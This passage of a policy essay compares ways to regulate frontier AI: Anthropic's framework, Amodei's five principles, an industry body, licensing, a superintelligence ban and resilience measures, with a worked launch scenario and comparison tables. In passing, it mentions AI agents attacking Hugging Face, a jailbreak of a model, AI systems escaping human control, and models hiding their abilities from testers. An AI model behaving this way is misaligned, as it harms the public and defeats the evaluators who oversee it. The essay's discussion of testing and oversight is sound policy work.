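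Anthropic's framework covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An independent evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. Fines would increase with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. An agency could also bar a company from releasing more models until it had corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

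The framework also lists ways to stop the agency from overreaching. One would let officials act only on a listed violation, such as a missing evaluation, or on a finding by the company or its evaluator that the model poses a significant risk. They could not act on their own assessment that a model was dangerous. Another would make them go to court for each penalty. The framework's definition of a reportable incident is nearly the same as California's, so it might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face a month later.

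In November, Amodei went further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists his principles for legislation:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block training and internal use as well as releases.
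3. Embedded evaluators get roughly employee-like access to every frontier company.
4. A speed limit, perhaps in the form of a waiting period, prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The biggest change is that the state could intervene before a model reaches customers. A model can do harm before it goes on sale, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, whereas an aircraft is dangerous mainly in flight. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a "complete solution", because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

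A government can also misuse the power to stop a model. In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. Anthropic said the directive effectively forced it to switch off two models for all customers, according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The company disputed how serious the flaw was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The restriction was temporary, but it showed that the US government could already stop a model quickly on disputed evidence, without a licensing law. This supports Amodei's demand for a well-defined procedure, though a president who dislikes a company may be able to evade one.

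In response to Sacks's other complaints, Amodei says that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the leading companies and exempt smaller ones. To keep China from catching up, he would combine domestic regulation with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and with better protection against theft. This answer depends on the controls working, because otherwise the companies that regulation slows down would lose ground to Chinese competitors.

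A testing agency would also need experts. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency, because the US now applies old laws to technologies and companies they were not written for. IFP, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the existing federal testing centre. That is about 6% of FINRA's budget, although FINRA has far more firms to supervise. OpenAI has also proposed a stronger CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for simply listing duties that have to be met in sequence and depend on prerequisites the plan does not state. Any testing law faces a similar problem, since a duty to pass a test has little effect until somebody has developed the test and trained the testers.

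### Who should set the pace

Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let Anthropic shape the rules at all. In a reply to Amodei's September essay, he argued that its proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He thinks bank supervisors, which Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

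Karpf's most practical point is that pay can compromise an evaluator's independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for $80,000 will eventually apply for a job there, and may not want to offend a future employer. If the evaluator earns as much as the staff, the money probably comes from people with a stake in the company.

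Karpf is less fair in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had already proposed in June letting the government block models. But the problem of pay would remain under a mandatory system. Officials at a licensing agency would earn less than the people they supervised. The staff of Thomas's industry body could earn market salaries, but they would depend on the companies' fees. Anthropic's framework suggests a waiting period before evaluators can take a job in the industry, and a common fund to pay them. These measures would help, though a long waiting period might discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

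### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Under the bill, Congress would set the main rule itself by outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

A ban does not require anyone to decide which safeguards are good enough, but somebody still has to define what it forbids. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. This ban is close to Amodei's fourth principle, though Amodei would let companies continue after a wait. Both proposals would need a way to distinguish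 self-improvement from the ordinary use of AI to write code.

The other main objection is that an American ban would not bind China. Supporters of a halt have therefore proposed an international agreement led by the two countries, with limits on the size of training runs and inspectors who track AI chips. Such an agreement seems distant, but the two governments have begun to cooperate a little. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

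Congress may prefer milder rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had won little support, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed.

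### Preparing society for failure

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative, but think that slow change in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. In the second half of its framework, Anthropic similarly argues for disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from.

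Resilience works even if the attacker uses a foreign model or one whose weights anyone can download, neither of which an American licensing agency could recall. Governments would write the plans and pay for most of them. If they relied on resilience alone, AI companies would lose nothing for breaking a rule, and a developer could leave the public to pay for its carelessness. Anthropic warns that such defences take years to build. They would also do more against a disease outbreak than against AI systems that had escaped human control. They are still worth pursuing, since a government can build up vaccine production while it debates licensing.

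### One model under three designs

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in a week. Its staff have just finished a test in which novices used the model to plan laboratory work on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. The novices got 62% of the steps right, above the 60% threshold for biological risk. The executives still want to launch, arguing that two points are within the margin of error and that the company's classifiers will block such requests.

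Under a voluntary framework, only the company's executives and directors can stop the launch. They can do so within an hour, on any evidence they find persuasive, including one scientist's worry. They can also dismiss the result as noise or raise the threshold to 65%. An embedded evaluator may see the score that day but can only object and perhaps publish.

Under Thomas's supervised body, a score above the threshold would legally require the developer to submit further tests before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to add safeguards or cancel the release. If the tests took a month, they would delay the launch by at least three weeks. A developer that launched anyway would face a suspension and a fine with the force of federal law. If the industry body did nothing, the supervising agency could sue.

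The body would learn of the score only if the developer reported it, and a developer in a hurry might repeat the test until it got 59%. Counting every attempt, with an evaluator on site to enforce the rule, would make that harder. Members could also misuse the quick procedure for minor rule changes, since Thomas would let updates to test benchmarks take effect at once. If they decided that week that the benchmark was too strict and loosened it, the developer could launch on schedule, and under a 60-day rule like the SEC's, the agency might not reverse the change for two months. If the model was open, anyone could have copied its weights by then.

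Under a licensing agency, the developer could not launch without approval. It would have to show that the model was safe enough with its classifiers, and an unsure official could refuse or wait. If the agency had approved the model before the new result, the developer would have to report the result, and the agency could suspend the licence the same day if the law gave it emergency powers. Amodei's proposal might be much weaker in practice. If all of Anthropic's suggested limits applied, the developer or its evaluator would have to find significant risk, and officials would then need a court order. They might not get both within a week, though the framework allows for emergency orders.

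| | Voluntary framework | Supervised industry body | Licensing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the launch | Executives and directors | The industry body, or the supervising agency through a court | The agency |
| How fast | Within an hour, if they want to | As soon as the developer reports the score | At once, because there is no launch without approval |
| Evidence for a delay | Whatever the company's leaders accept | One score above the threshold | None; the developer has to prove safety |
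| If nobody decides | The launch goes ahead | The launch waits for the further tests | The launch waits for approval |
| Cost if the 62% was a fluke | None, if the company launches | A few weeks | Weeks or months, depending on staff |

A company's executives should not decide alone whether to wait, because the company can lose only what it owns and so has less reason to wait than the public does.

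### The designs on the five tests

| Design | Coverage | Precision | Verification | Penalty for breach | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company rules and liability (Sacks) | Any company that victims can sue | Low, since courts decide afterwards what the law required | Little before harm occurs, unless the law requires audits | Lost customers, and damages up to what the company owns | Days for company rules, years for case law |
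| Supervised industry body (Thomas) | Every company above set thresholds | High, if members share the same tests | The body's inspectors, with an agency above them | Fines, suspension of a model, closure | At once for minor changes, months for major ones |
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Every company that the law requires to hire a regulator | Government sets the results, private regulators the details | Licensed auditors, whom the government has to check | No approval for the model | Fast for private rules |
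| Private governance (Ball, SB 813) | Companies that opt in | Varies between bodies in Ball's plan; a commission sets standards in SB 813 | Certified private bodies | Loss of liability protection | Fast for private rules, slower for a commission's |
| Compulsory insurance | Every company that the law requires to insure | Depends on the policy | Insurers, with their own money at risk | Higher premiums, or no cover | Whenever the policy comes up for renewal |
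| Testing regime (Amodei) | The largest developers | Four named risks, but officials must define "unacceptable" | An agency or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Fines that grow with revenue, and blocked models | Yearly review of who is covered; agency rules in between |
| Ban (Sanders and Casar) | Everyone under US law | Depends on how the law defines superintelligence | A new federal department | Loss of the right to build the system | A new law |

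People favour different designs partly because they disagree about facts, most obviously about how close the danger is. Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), while Amodei expects severe damage to become possible within months. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that organisations will adopt AI slowly, governments have more time to build an agency and to learn from small accidents.

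They also disagree about how well tests can identify a dangerous model. Licensing, auditing and insurance all depend on such tests. If models can hide their abilities, an agency would unknowingly approve some dangerous ones, which would strengthen the case for limits on development and for resilience. Researchers can investigate this by training models with hidden dangerous abilities and measuring how often independent testers detect those abilities.

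Sacks and Amodei also disagree about how regulation would affect the US lead over China. Sacks thinks that approval queues would handicap American companies, while Amodei thinks that export controls and better security can preserve enough of a lead to slow down safely. Who is right depends on how large the lead is and how many chips get past the controls, and governments could measure both better than they do now.

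Thomas doubts that a government agency can attract and keep enough experts under its rules on hiring and pay, while supporters of CAISI think a larger budget would help a great deal. Congress could test this fairly cheaply by giving CAISI the $84 million and seeing whom it can hire.
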